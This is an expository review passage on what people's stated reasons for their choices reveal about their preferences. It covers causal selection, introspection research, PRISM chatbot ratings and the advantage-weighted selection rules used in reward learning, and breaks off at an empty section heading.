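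They also point out that the ability to decode explanations does not explain why people prefer the causes they do. Listeners could infer just as much if everyone did the reverse, naming the normal cause when the outcome needed both causes and the abnormal one when either was enough. As Woodward argued, usefulness for action can explain the direction of the pattern, and the experiment with switches shows that people respond to usefulness. Usefulness may also explain why the preference for normal causes is weaker than the preference for abnormal ones. The abnormal cause is more surprising in both cases, but when either cause is enough, the normal one is better to change. When the outcome needs both, the abnormal cause is also the better one to change.

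It is harder to establish whether people imagine a listener when nobody has asked them anything. The participants who rated urns and balls had no one to advise. Their judgements could reflect a habit learned from talking to others, or people might judge causes this way for other reasons and it also helps them communicate.

### Which listener does the person have in mind?

For a reward learner, the important result is that the same person, with the same weights, can give different reasons for the same choice. The selection model needs another condition:

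P(named reason | weights, situation, audience)

Here the audience means what the speaker thinks the learner already knows and will do with the answer. As with the toy boxes, the same words can be strong or weak evidence. If people talking to someone who knows nothing about the city name the more important feature 80% of the time, "because it's quiet" raises the probability that quiet matters more from 0.5 to 0.8. If they think the listener takes short commutes for granted, they might name the quiet 95% of the time when it matters more and 85% of the time when the commute does, and the probability rises only to 0.53. (The percentages are invented.)

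People's assumptions about what the listener knows can also change during learning. Someone using a flat-finding app might mention the commute in the first few comparisons and then stop, because they assume the app has already learned that it matters to them. An app that counted mentions would wrongly infer that they had stopped caring about the commute.

People may also misjudge what information the learner lacks. An app that lists every flat's commute has data on its length but not on how much the user minds it. Similarly, Bob knew that the house had a thatched roof but not that thatch could cause fires, so it was useful to tell him "because of the thatch". Users who recognise this difference will still mention the commute, while others will mention only what the listing leaves out, such as the noise. None of these experiments had people explain the same choice to listeners who knew different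 things, so the size of this effect is unknown. A learner that relies on reasons should therefore have a way to find out what information the person thinks it has, such as a direct question.

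## Explaining one's own choice: kinds of reason and self-knowledge

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who judged fires, coloured balls or somebody else's behaviour. Someone explaining why they took flat A is explaining their own deliberate choice, so they can give kinds of explanation that make no sense for a fire. They might also know the cause better than an observer would, though psychologists have disagreed about this since the 1970s.

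### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

Anne studied all night and was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well in a test. She decided to study in light of that wish, but she didn't decide to be nervous. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson use this example to introduce Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. According to the theory, people explain unintentional behaviour by citing whatever caused it, much as they would explain a fire. For intentional actions they mostly cite reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that the person acted on.

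A reason has to meet two conditions. The person must have been aware of it, so "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" stops making sense if Anne didn't know he had helped. It must also make the action reasonable. Someone who wants to get fitter and believes that running will help has a reason to go running.

People sometimes explain an action by what led to the person's reasons rather than by the reasons themselves. They might say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, or because her whole family is apolitical. Kim presumably never thought "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Malle calls this a causal history of reasons, and it can include personality, upbringing, culture and unconscious motives. His scheme also includes enabling factors, such as skill, effort and opportunity, which explain how someone managed to do what they intended.

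Malle and colleagues asked 139 students to recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. For their own intentional actions, the students gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories. For other people's, they gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories. They also cited beliefs more than desires when explaining themselves (0.90 versus 0.56), and desires more than beliefs when explaining others (0.74 versus 0.32).

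In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to personality. The students' explanations did not fit this theory, and a meta-analysis of 173 earlier studies had found an average effect close to zero.

Malle and colleagues give two explanations for the pattern they found. First, people usually remember what they considered when they decided, while an observer has to guess, and it is easier to guess a person's wants than their beliefs about the options. Second, people like to appear rational, and reasons make them look more rational than causal histories do. A flat hunter who copied a friend may therefore still say "it's quiet". This is another way the audience can affect the answer.

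### Goals and preconditions

John McClure and Denis Hilton studied when people explain an action by its goal and when they cite a precondition, something that had to be in place first. If a woman buys a sandwich, "she was hungry" is a better explanation than "she had some money on her". If she buys a castle, most people would rather hear how she got the money than why she wanted the castle.

In *Constraints on equifinality* (2001), McClure, Densley and colleagues had participants judge goals and preconditions as explanations for moderate and extreme desirable events. Goals were the better explanations of common events, but preconditions were as good or better for extreme ones. Participants also thought that people had less control over the extreme events, and they rated goals as better explanations the more control they thought people had. *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal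 question how or why?* (2001) notes that the framing of the question also influences whether people choose a goal or a precondition.

This looks like the preference for abnormal causes again, since nearly everybody can afford a sandwich but hardly anyone can afford a castle. It also suggests when people will give a reward learner reasons that have little to do with their values. In a pairwise comparison, the person can freely choose either option, so there is no obstacle to explain. But someone who found flat A after a year of rejections might say "because the landlord accepted me", and a person guiding a robot arm along a strange path might say that the arm couldn't reach the other way. Such answers are useful evidence of which options were available, but they don't show how much the person values any feature.

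### What makes an explanation of a choice satisfying

Malle's theory predicts what kind of explanation people will give, but not which particular reason. In *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni proposed two principles that could narrow down the reason. An explanation has "rational support" if the choice makes sense for someone with the stated likes and beliefs. It is simple if it mentions few factors. For example, a driver might be speeding because she is late, because she doesn't know the limit, or because her speedometer is broken. Each explanation is satisfying alone, but all three together seem excessive.

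They measured rational support as the probability that a person with these likes and beliefs would make the choice, and used simplicity as the prior probability of the explanation. A reward learner does nearly the same calculation if it starts by assuming that most weights are zero.

In the first experiment, 105 people saw a row of seats at a meeting, where Alice, Bob and Carol were already sitting and Lori had just chosen a seat. They rated 13 explanations of her choice, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Bob". When Lori sat as close as possible to Alice and as far as possible from Carol, people preferred the explanations that mentioned one or both of these facts. They rated "near Alice" one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than "near Alice, but far from Bob and Carol", although Lori's seat was the best choice under both explanations.

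The product of rational support and simplicity correlated at 0.87 with the average ratings. When Jern and colleagues rescaled the products into probabilities, so that a higher value for one of the 13 explanations left less for the others, the correlation fell to 0.48. Rational support alone reached 0.73. Apparently people rated each explanation separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of belief among them. A replication with 85 people gave similar results. Another 45 people wrote their own explanations, and all but six of these matched one of the 13, so the list left out little.

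Simplicity did not matter when the explanations differed in what somebody knew. One hundred participants rated explanations of why a man who liked or disliked clowns had picked a particular seat at a show. Rational support alone predicted the ratings best, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.86, possibly because a statement about knowledge implies more than it mentions. For example, if Jacob believed that the clown would be on stage A, he also believed that the magician would not be there.

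People do not always want the shortest explanation of a preference. In a 1984 study that Jern and colleagues discuss, participants thought it more probable that John chose Dartmouth College because it was prestigious and offered a good course in his subject than because of its prestige alone. Many colleges are prestigious, so prestige does little to explain why he chose Dartmouth. But when John drove past an Italian restaurant, "he was not hungry" was enough, and participants did not favour adding that he disliked Italian food.

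Rational support, like the contrast with flat B, rules out the rent as a reason for taking flat A, but it doesn't settle whether the person will name the quiet or the commute. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person who cared only about the commute (+2) would choose A with probability 0.88, and one who cared only about quiet (+1.5) with probability 0.82. Rational support therefore slightly favours the commute, the larger contribution, but it ignores how common each feature is. It also describes how observers rate explanations, whereas the person who chose the flat doesn't have to work out which preferences would make the choice sensible, unless they are as uncertain about their own reasons as an observer.

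### Beliefs as explanations

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, tested which beliefs people mention when they describe what someone else is thinking. Participants watched a player in a computer game look for keys in closed boxes. Suppose the player needs a blue key and walks to box 1. It sounds natural to say "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1", but odd to say "The player believes that box 2 is empty", though that may be just as true.

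The researchers scored each statement in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativeness was how much the statement would change the beliefs of a listener who could see the boxes but had not inferred anything from the player's moves. Causal relevance combined necessity and sufficiency, as in the model by Icard and colleagues. To calculate this, they imagined changing the belief and asked whether the player would still have made the same moves. They multiplied the necessity and sufficiency terms instead of adding them, so any belief the player was certain to hold received a score of zero.

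Forty-one people ranked three statements in each of 18 scenarios. The table gives the correlation between each model's average rankings and theirs.

| What the model scores | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativeness | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativeness | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance did best even though the instructions mentioned neither explanation nor a particular listener. This supports the view that people care about causes when nobody is asking for advice. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the causal model's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the model that combined accuracy and informativeness, and most scenarios did not distinguish between the two models.

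Imagining alternatives works less well for some other facts about a person. In *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*, Brockbank, Yang and colleagues showed 150 people an optimistic and a pessimistic farmer, who planned different routes to collect berries. Some participants judged whether a farmer's harvest would have been different if the farmer had started somewhere else, and a simulation's predictions correlated strongly with their answers (0.82). Others judged whether it would have been different if the farmer had shared the other's optimism or pessimism. The correlation was then 0.37, too low to rule out chance. A weight in a reward function is more like optimism than like a starting point, so people may also find it hard to imagine how they would have chosen if they had minded noise less.

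When a person explains a choice by naming a goal, the listener can infer what would have happened in other circumstances. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss this advantage over other explanations in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. Someone who means to drive home will still get there if the usual road is closed. In their study, 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rated the explanations. The raters preferred explanations that referred to a purpose over those that described how events could have gone differently, whether they thought the driver was a human or a machine. A reward learner can use a goal in the same way. If flat A had fallen through, a person who wanted quiet would probably have looked for another quiet flat.

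### Which reasons bear on the reward?

Malle's scheme separates answers that sound alike but tell a reward learner different things.

| Answer to "why did you take flat A?" | Kind of explanation | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I wanted some quiet" | desire | the person values quiet |
| "It's quiet" | belief, stated as a fact | the person thought A was quiet, and presumably values quiet |
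| "I thought it was closer" | belief, marked as a belief | the person thought A was closer, perhaps wrongly, and presumably values being close |
| "I grew up in the countryside" | causal history | something in the person's past affected what they want or believe |
| "A friend told me before it was advertised" | enabling factor | how the person was able to get the flat |

"It's quiet" is grammatically a belief, though a reward learner would usually treat it as a statement of what the person likes. Malle and colleagues point out that people think about the world, not their own beliefs, so someone who turned on a sprinkler says "because the plants were dry" and not "because I believed that the plants were dry". In their study, the students explained their own actions with an average of 1.20 beliefs stated as facts and 0.24 marked with words such as "I thought". The sprinkler explanation also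 leaves out the wish for healthy plants, which a listener infers by assuming that the person acted sensibly.

Adding "I thought" usually distances the speaker from the belief. "I thought it was closer" suggests that the person has since looked at a map. In that case, the learner should calculate the contribution from what the person believed at the time:

contribution = weight × (believed value for A − believed value for B)

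Suppose that two flats differ only in their commute, and the person chose the one with the longer commute by mistake. Before the choice, the learner thought it equally likely that a short commute had a weight of 2 or of 0. With the true distances, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the choice a probability of 0.12 for a weight of 2 and 0.5 for a weight of 0, so the probability of the larger weight falls to 0.19. With the believed distances, the first figure is 0.88, and the probability of the larger weight rises to 0.64. The same choice counts for or against the commute, depending on whether the learner takes the mistake into account. (This leaves out whatever the learner could infer from the fact that the person brought up the commute at all.)

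A person's explanation can rest on a mistaken belief without revealing it. If they have never checked the map, they will just say "it's closer". The learner can detect that this conflicts with its own data, but then it has to infer whether the person is wrong about the distance or means something else by "closer", such as fewer changes of train.

### Do people know why they chose?

All of this assumes that people have access to the reasons they acted on. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied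 that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked for a cause consult their general ideas about what would be a plausible one. On this account, they answer correctly when the real cause happens to be plausible, but miss causes that nobody would think of. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that outsiders who only heard about an experiment named much the same influences as the participants.

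If this is how people answer, a reason contains little information about the individual. In the toy-box example, "because it's bigger" raised the probability that size mattered from 0.5 to 0.9, if people named the property that mattered nine times out of ten. Now suppose that half of them don't know what moved them, and that these people mention size 80% of the time because it seems sensible. Then people say "bigger" 85% of the time when size matters and 45% of the time when colour does, and the probability rises only to 0.65. (The percentages are again invented.)

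Critics soon questioned the evidence. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant in such experiments typically saw only one version of the situation. The researchers could see an effect by comparing two groups, but no participant could make that comparison. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more reliably while they work on a task, or just after it, than when they are later asked for a general explanation.

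The stocking study may not show that people misreport their reasons either. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it was no worse than the best so far. If so, position affected the choice only through the order of inspection. A shopper who said "this pair seemed at least as good" would have described the decision correctly, and would have been correct to deny liking things on the right.

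In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this "choice blindness". They found that these explanations were about as specific and confident as explanations of real choices, so a learner could not tell the two apart by their wording.

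Choice blindness experiments show that people can give a convincing reason that played no part in their choice, but not that they do so whenever they explain a choice they really made. The participants had good reason to think they were looking at the face they had picked, and they may have only slightly preferred it to the other stranger's. Someone who chose a quiet flat after a month of comparing would probably notice if the landlord handed over the keys to a noisy one.

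Other researchers have compared people's reports with weights estimated from many of their judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises this work as finding that people have partial insight into their own weights, and that how much they seem to have depends on how researchers measure it.

In more recent work, Adam Morris and colleagues fitted models to people's choices between options with several attributes, then compared the models with the same people's accounts of how they had chosen. The accounts were considerably more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's argument would suggest. In tasks like these, participants can see the attributes and compare them deliberately and repeatedly. Choosing a flat from a table of rents and commutes is similar, but choosing between two pieces of writing is less so, because much of what affects a reader has no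 label.

### Reasons and ratings of chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues studied this harder case with PRISM, a public data set from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how important various attributes of a chatbot's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 scored answers in all. After each conversation, participants rated how well the top answer had done on seven attributes, and how important each attribute had been in choosing it. Chen and colleagues treat these importance ratings as the participants' reasons.

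To find out what people rewarded, they measured 12 features of each text and fitted a weighted sum:

score = baseline for the conversation + Σ weight × feature + effects of the model and the screen position + noise

Because of the baseline, the weights depend only on differences between answers to the same message. Seven of the features were meant to match the attributes in the survey. For instance, the similarity in meaning between answer and message stood for helpfulness. The survey did not cover the other five. The table gives the change in score for an increase of one standard deviation in some of them.

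| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | no | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | no | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | no | +1.93 |
| Coherence | yes | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with people's scores, although nobody had asked them about it. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and at that size a longer answer often contains more worth reading, so the association doesn't show that people liked padding. Something else correlated with length could also explain it. When Chen and colleagues compared pairs of answers from the same model later in the conversations, length still had the largest weight, but it was only 1.84.

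The reasons participants gave were only weakly related to the measured text features. The standardised coefficient between a reason and its matching feature was 0.031, and for length it was 0.045. Participants' own judgement of how well the answer did on the same attribute predicted the reason far better, with a coefficient of 0.55. People who said they chose an answer because it was factual also tended to think it was factual, regardless of the measured features.

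This could mean that people don't know what drives their scores, but the feature measures are part of the problem. The measure for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. Length was more closely related, so answers that people called informative were often long. The match between reasons and perceptions may also be overstated, because participants gave both at the same time, in similar words and after the whole conversation. They might have judged the answer first and worked out the reasons afterwards.

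A further test suggests that people do have some insight. Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. People who gave an attribute high priority in the survey gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. The average effect of priorities on the weights was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the text features. The effect disappeared (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different attribute. However, the opinions were averaged over many raters, so they are less noisy than a measurement of a single text, which may explain part of the difference from the text features.

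People's written comments were more useful for learning about length than the relative priorities from the survey, which did not detectably predict the weight on length. Participants could comment after each conversation, and a program searched the comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". It found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. If someone had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the fitted line would lower the weight on length by 6.16 points, more than cancelling the average weight of 5.56. Hardly anyone asked that often, so this estimate extrapolates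 far beyond most of the data.

A request did not detectably predict the weight estimated from the same conversation. This is puzzling if a request explains those particular scores, but four answers are too few to estimate a weight well. The program also detected requests imperfectly. A human coder agreed with about three-quarters of those it flagged and estimated that it had missed around four-fifths of all requests.

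This information about individuals did little to help predict which answers they would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding people's reasons from other conversations did not detectably improve this figure, and adding their comments raised it by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the average person raised it by 1.11 points. People did differ consistently in how much they valued length, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate an individual's weight. People's reasons were much more consistent from one conversation to the next than the estimated weights were. A reward learner should not treat this consistency as proof of accuracy, since people can repeat the same wrong explanation.

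### Not knowing, selecting and describing

A named reason can differ from the main cause of a choice in three ways. The person may not know the cause, like the shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings. They may know it but mention something else, like the flat hunter who cares more about the commute but says "it's quiet" because quiet flats are rare. Or they may name the cause but describe it at a different level than a researcher does, as when the person calls an answer informative and the researcher has measured its length.

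These call for different remedies. If the flat hunter is only selecting, the learner can ask how much each feature mattered, and they will rate the commute above the quiet. If a person doesn't know the cause, their ratings will be wrong too. More questions won't help, so the learner has to rely on choices between options that differ in one feature at a time. If the problem is the level of description, the person's answers will look wrong against the learner's own features but will predict choices once the learner measures what the person perceives. The test with other participants' opinions worked this way.

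PRISM provides no evidence about selection in the ordinary sense, because participants rated all seven listed attributes instead of picking one. Length was not on the list, so the ratings cannot show whether participants were aware of it. The comments show that at least some were.

It is also unclear which level a reward learner should aim for. Suppose someone scores long answers highly because they seem more informative. Length and apparent informativeness both cause the score, since length raises it by making the answer seem informative. If the person later found that a long answer was repetitive, they would probably lower its score, and they might explain the original score by saying "I thought it was more informative". Like the choice of the flat that turned out to be further away, the original score was based on a mistaken belief. The weight on length describes how this person scores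 answers at a glance, but the reason they gave is closer to what they want from an answer.

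## Advantage weighting: the selection rule used in reward learning

Several research groups have used advantage-weighted selection, a model in which only the features' contributions to the value of the chosen option affect which one a person names. The probability of naming a feature grows exponentially with its contribution.

### Two published formulas

In their driving study, Basu and colleagues asked which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference" between two ways of driving, A and B. They modelled the answer like this:

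P(j named) = exp(β × wⱼ × |fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B)|) / Σₖ exp(β × wₖ × |fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula uses only the size of the difference, not its direction. The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, so the probabilities add up to 1. A large β describes someone who nearly always names the feature with the highest score, and a β of 0 describes someone who answers at random. The learner uses the formula as the last factor in Bayes' rule.

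Hwang and colleagues kept the direction and left out β:

Δⱼ = wⱼ × (fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B))

P(j named) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

Here A is the preferred option, and Δⱼ is the feature's contribution. They used this formula to write synthetic reasons, not to interpret real ones. In their second set of experiments, a simulated robot arm moved a puck, and the true reward was a sum of components such as grip, lifting and progress towards a goal. For 2,000 pairs of short clips in each of three tasks, a program marked the clip with the higher total as preferred, used the formula to draw a component, and attached a stock sentence such as "lifts puck cleanly". The simulated person therefore never picked the worse clip but sometimes gave a minor reason for picking the better one.

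A third version appears in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024). The robot shows a single movement, and the person suggests an improvement, such as "move farther from the stove". Simulated users pick the feature to mention by the same exponential rule, with the best possible movement in place of A and the one they have just seen in place of B. The learner assumes the suggestion would improve the movement more than any other remark the person could have made.

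All three versions borrow from the standard model of choice. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reward learning most often treats human feedback as "Boltzmann-rational", which is the same exponential form applied to options. Hwang and colleagues cite two theories to justify applying it to reasons. R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom (1959) states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model, a person adds random noise to each option's utility and picks the highest, which gives the exponential formula if the noise has a particular distribution. Hwang and colleagues add that real users probably cite the dominant factor most of the time and a secondary one occasionally. A program that always named the largest contribution would imitate a perfect annotator and produce less varied reasons.

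This is a reasonable argument for some randomness. But McFadden's model describes how people choose once each option has a utility, not what the utility of giving a reason is. Equating that utility with the feature's contribution is a separate assumption that neither theory supports.

### What "advantage" means here

Hwang and colleagues call the contributions "component-wise advantages". In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action usually compares it with the best action available at that moment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define it as the total reward the robot can expect if it takes the action and then behaves optimally, minus what it could expect by behaving optimally from the start. This advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. A component-wise advantage instead concerns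 one feature of two finished clips, can be positive, and ignores what happens after the clips end.

That last difference can affect how well the rule predicts people's reasons. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that speeds towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second car touches the wall, yet most people would presumably prefer the second clip. If asked why, they might say "because it avoided the crash". Neither clip contains a crash, so the component-wise advantage for avoiding one is zero, and the rule gives this sensible reason a low probability.

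### Evidence from learning to drive

Basu and colleagues tested their method on seven driving features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. They simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights. After up to 40 questions, they compared a learner that received only the users' choices with one that also received the feature most responsible for each choice.

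With simulated users who never made mistakes, naming features helped on all four of the researchers' measures, though not equally. The F statistic, which compares a method's effect with random variation, was 374 for the probability the learner assigned to the true weights, 10.1 for how well the car drove under the learned reward, and 4.9 for the similarity between the learner's best guess and the true weights.

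The researchers then asked a few real people to answer such questions, to find realistic noise levels. The best-fitting β for naming features was 3.8. At that β, a feature that contributes 0.5 more than another is 6.7 times as likely to be named. The β for the choices themselves was 1.6 when people only compared clips and 5.65 when they also named features. For a reward difference of 0.3, this increase raises the probability of choosing the better clip from 0.62 to 0.84. Basu and colleagues had not expected the increase. They point out that the choices may have been easier because their program picked clips that differed in very few features when it was going to ask about features. Most users also thought that answering the feature question helped them compare the clips.

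The learner again learned more from simulated users with realistic noise when they named features. Another test varied how noisily the users named features while the learner still assumed a β of 2.5. The results ranged from about as good as learning from choices alone, when users named features at random, to about as good as learning from perfect users. So the method can tolerate a wrong noise level, but all these users still followed the selection rule.

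A more realistic model of the user made learning less accurate in one case that Basu and colleagues report. They let simulated users say "I don't know" when the formula gave all seven features nearly the same probability (within 0.066 of one seventh). This raised the learner's final probability for the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016, but when the learner also accounted for these possible skips, the probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that accounting for skips interfered with how the program selected its questions.

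Finally, ten students with driving experience answered 20 questions of each type, then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new scenes. They chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This is good evidence for asking feature questions, though some of the improvement may have come from the easier choices. It is weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers did not fit a rival rule, and the fitted β shows how closely people's answers followed the contributions only if the rule has the right form. The study by Yang and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its ten participants gave the language-based method average scores 23.9% higher than a method based on choices, but the researchers used only simulated users, who followed the exponential rule, to test the assumption about which remark a person makes.

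### Only contributions matter

For the two flats, with β at 1, the signed formula of Hwang and colleagues gives these probabilities:

| Feature | Contribution to choosing A | exp(contribution) | Probability of being named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | +2 | 7.39 | 0.62 |
| Noise | +1.5 | 4.48 | 0.38 |
| Rent | −3.2 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The main property of the rule appears when we divide one probability by another. The sum below the line is the same for both, so it cancels:

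P(commute) / P(quiet) = exp(Δ for commute − Δ for quiet) = exp(0.5) = 1.65

The log odds therefore equal the difference between the two contributions (times β, in versions that have one). They don't depend on the share of quiet flats in the city, who is asking, or what the person choosing paid attention to. Unlike the choice model of Merker and colleagues, the published selection rules have no attention coefficients, so under these rules someone who never noticed the noise could still give it as a reason.

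The rent also has almost no effect under advantage weighting. If its contribution shrinks from −3.2 to −1, the commute's probability goes from 0.62 to 0.60 and the quiet's from 0.38 to 0.37. With the same change, either advantage alone is enough for flat A to win, and the causal-strength models switch from the quiet to the commute.

The rule indirectly reflects whether a feature was pivotal, meaning that the person would have chosen differently without it. If losing one advantage would have reversed the choice and losing another would not, the first must be larger, because only its loss takes the total below zero. The rule therefore ranks it higher, but not much higher. When the rent contributes −1.8, only the commute is pivotal, and the causal-strength models give the quiet a score of zero, but advantage weighting still gives it a probability of 0.37. If both advantages are pivotal, as in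 the original example, pivotality can't separate them. The experiments on events suggest that which one people name then depends on rarity, whereas the rule uses size.

Luce's axiom also has the surprising consequence that adding a further difference between the options leaves the relative probabilities of the existing causes unchanged, even when it changes which combinations of advantages are enough to decide the choice. If flat A also has a balcony that contributes +2, and half the flats in the city have one, the rule gives 0.38 each to the commute and the balcony and 0.23 to the quiet. The commute is still 1.65 times as likely to be named as the quiet, although any two of the three advantages now outweigh the rent, as in the game where a player needed coloured balls from two of three urns. With the stability s at 0.73, the effect size model gives 0.44 to the balcony, 0.33 to the quiet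 and 0.25 to the commute. The quiet now scores 1.3 times as high as the commute, down from 3.4 times without the balcony.

The probabilities also depend on how an engineer divides up the features. Suppose the learner replaces "commute" with "distance to the office" and "number of changes", which contribute +1 each. Quiet then becomes the most likely single reason, at 0.45, and each of the two commute features gets 0.27, although the person's values and the flats have not changed.

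Features on which the flats are identical cause a related problem. They contribute 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the rule does not exclude them. If the learner tracks ten such features, the rule gives a 46% chance that the person explains the choice with a feature the flats share. With β at 3.8, the chance is 0.4%. A learner that uses a low β should therefore leave tied features out of the sum.

### Losing the sign

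The version with absolute differences can go wrong in another way. Suppose the learner records rent as "cheapness", which the person values. Flat A is less cheap than B, so the difference is negative, but taking the absolute value removes the minus sign and rent enters the formula as +3.2. Rent then becomes the most likely explanation for choosing the more expensive flat, with a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the commute and 0.12 for the quiet.

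If the learner instead records rent as a cost, its weight is negative and its probability drops back to 0.003. So the prediction depends on an arbitrary decision about labelling. If all three features are costs (commuting time, noise and rent), their scores are −2, −1.5 and −3.2, and the most likely answer is noise, at 0.56, because it mattered least. When Basu and colleagues estimated β from their pilot data, they took the absolute value of the whole product, including the weight. This makes the labelling irrelevant, but it also ranks rent first either way.

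Basu and colleagues ignored direction so that the learner could use the named feature even after a wrong click. "The rent" makes no sense as an answer to "why did you choose A?", though someone might also give it if they took the question to be about what mattered most in the comparison, for or against. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that allows only features that favour the chosen option. For the flats, it gives 0.62 for the commute, 0.38 for the quiet and 0 for the rent, practically the same as the formula of Hwang and colleagues.

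### How the rule compares with what people do

A study of hotel choices is closer to flat hunting than the experiments with urns and rolling balls. In *A Study on Justifications for Choices*, Nunes, Miles and colleagues (2012) asked 100 people, mostly from their own social networks, to choose one of five real hotels in New York for a holiday with a friend. Participants then explained in writing why they had chosen that hotel and rejected each of the others, in enough detail to convince the friend. The study can't test the formula directly because the researchers did not estimate participants' weights, but some of its patterns are relevant.

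Several of them fit the rule. Of the 18 people who took the cheapest hotel, 11 gave a single critical attribute, essentially the price, as their reason. Some who chose a mid-priced hotel rejected two others because those cost more and had no refrigerator, but rejected the most expensive hotel, which also had no refrigerator, on price alone. An exponential rule predicts that people will drop the smaller reason as the price gap grows.

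Other patterns don't fit the rule either. Under the rule, a person names exactly one feature, but 56% of those who chose the most popular hotel listed several advantages, and another 25% weighed pros against cons. Among the 19 who chose a hotel that cost $5 more, 63% gave pros and cons. Nine of these 19 also mentioned the $5 when explaining why they rejected the cheaper hotel, and called it insignificant. The $5 contributed very little and counted against their choice, so the signed rule would make people very unlikely to mention it, but it was an obvious objection for the friend to raise. A few people mentioned facilities they did not care about, to explain why they would not pay for them.

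The table compares the signed version of the rule with these results and with the findings on contrast, abnormality, pivotality and audience.

| What people do | What advantage weighting predicts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely name a feature that is the same in both options | A contribution of 0, so a low probability if β is high or ties are few | agrees |
| Give a different reason when the foil changes | Contributions change with the foil; against flat C, the commute gets 0.79 | agrees, if the learner knows the foil |
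| Often name a feature that made a large difference, such as price | The largest contribution is the likeliest reason | agrees |
| Favour a factor that was pivotal over one that was not | The pivotal factor ranks first, but the other can stay close behind | agrees on the order only |
| Favour the rarer factor when the outcome needed both | The larger contribution, which for flat A is the common feature | opposite for flat A |
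| Favour the more common factor when either was enough | The larger contribution, which for flat A is also the common feature | same answer for a different reason |
| Choose reasons to suit what the listener knows or will do | The same probabilities for every listener | silent |
| Name two causes together | Exactly one feature | silent |
| Cite a precondition or something in their past | Only features of the options are possible answers | silent |

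The label "silent" in the row about listeners understates the problem, because a formula that leaves out the listener in effect predicts that the listener makes no difference. The two rows on rarity assume that people explain their own choices the same way they explain events.

Handling answers that name two causes would take more than adding a software feature. Konuk and colleagues found that people treat "A and B" as a cause in its own right, so splitting "it's quiet and close to work" into two separate answers would lose information. A learner could add the pair to its list of possible reasons and score it by the sum of the two contributions, 3.5. But that would make the pair 4.5 times as likely to be named as the commute alone, and under the same rule people would nearly always list every advantage they could think of.

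The rule can also fail because of its inputs. In the study of chatbot answers by Chen and colleagues, people's reasons followed their impressions of an answer rather than its measured features. Their opinion of an answer on one attribute predicted the importance of that attribute, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.58, while their opinions of its other attributes had average coefficients of at most 0.07. A contribution based on perceived values might therefore have worked much better than one based on counts of words and numbers, even with the same exponential formula.

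### The case for the rule

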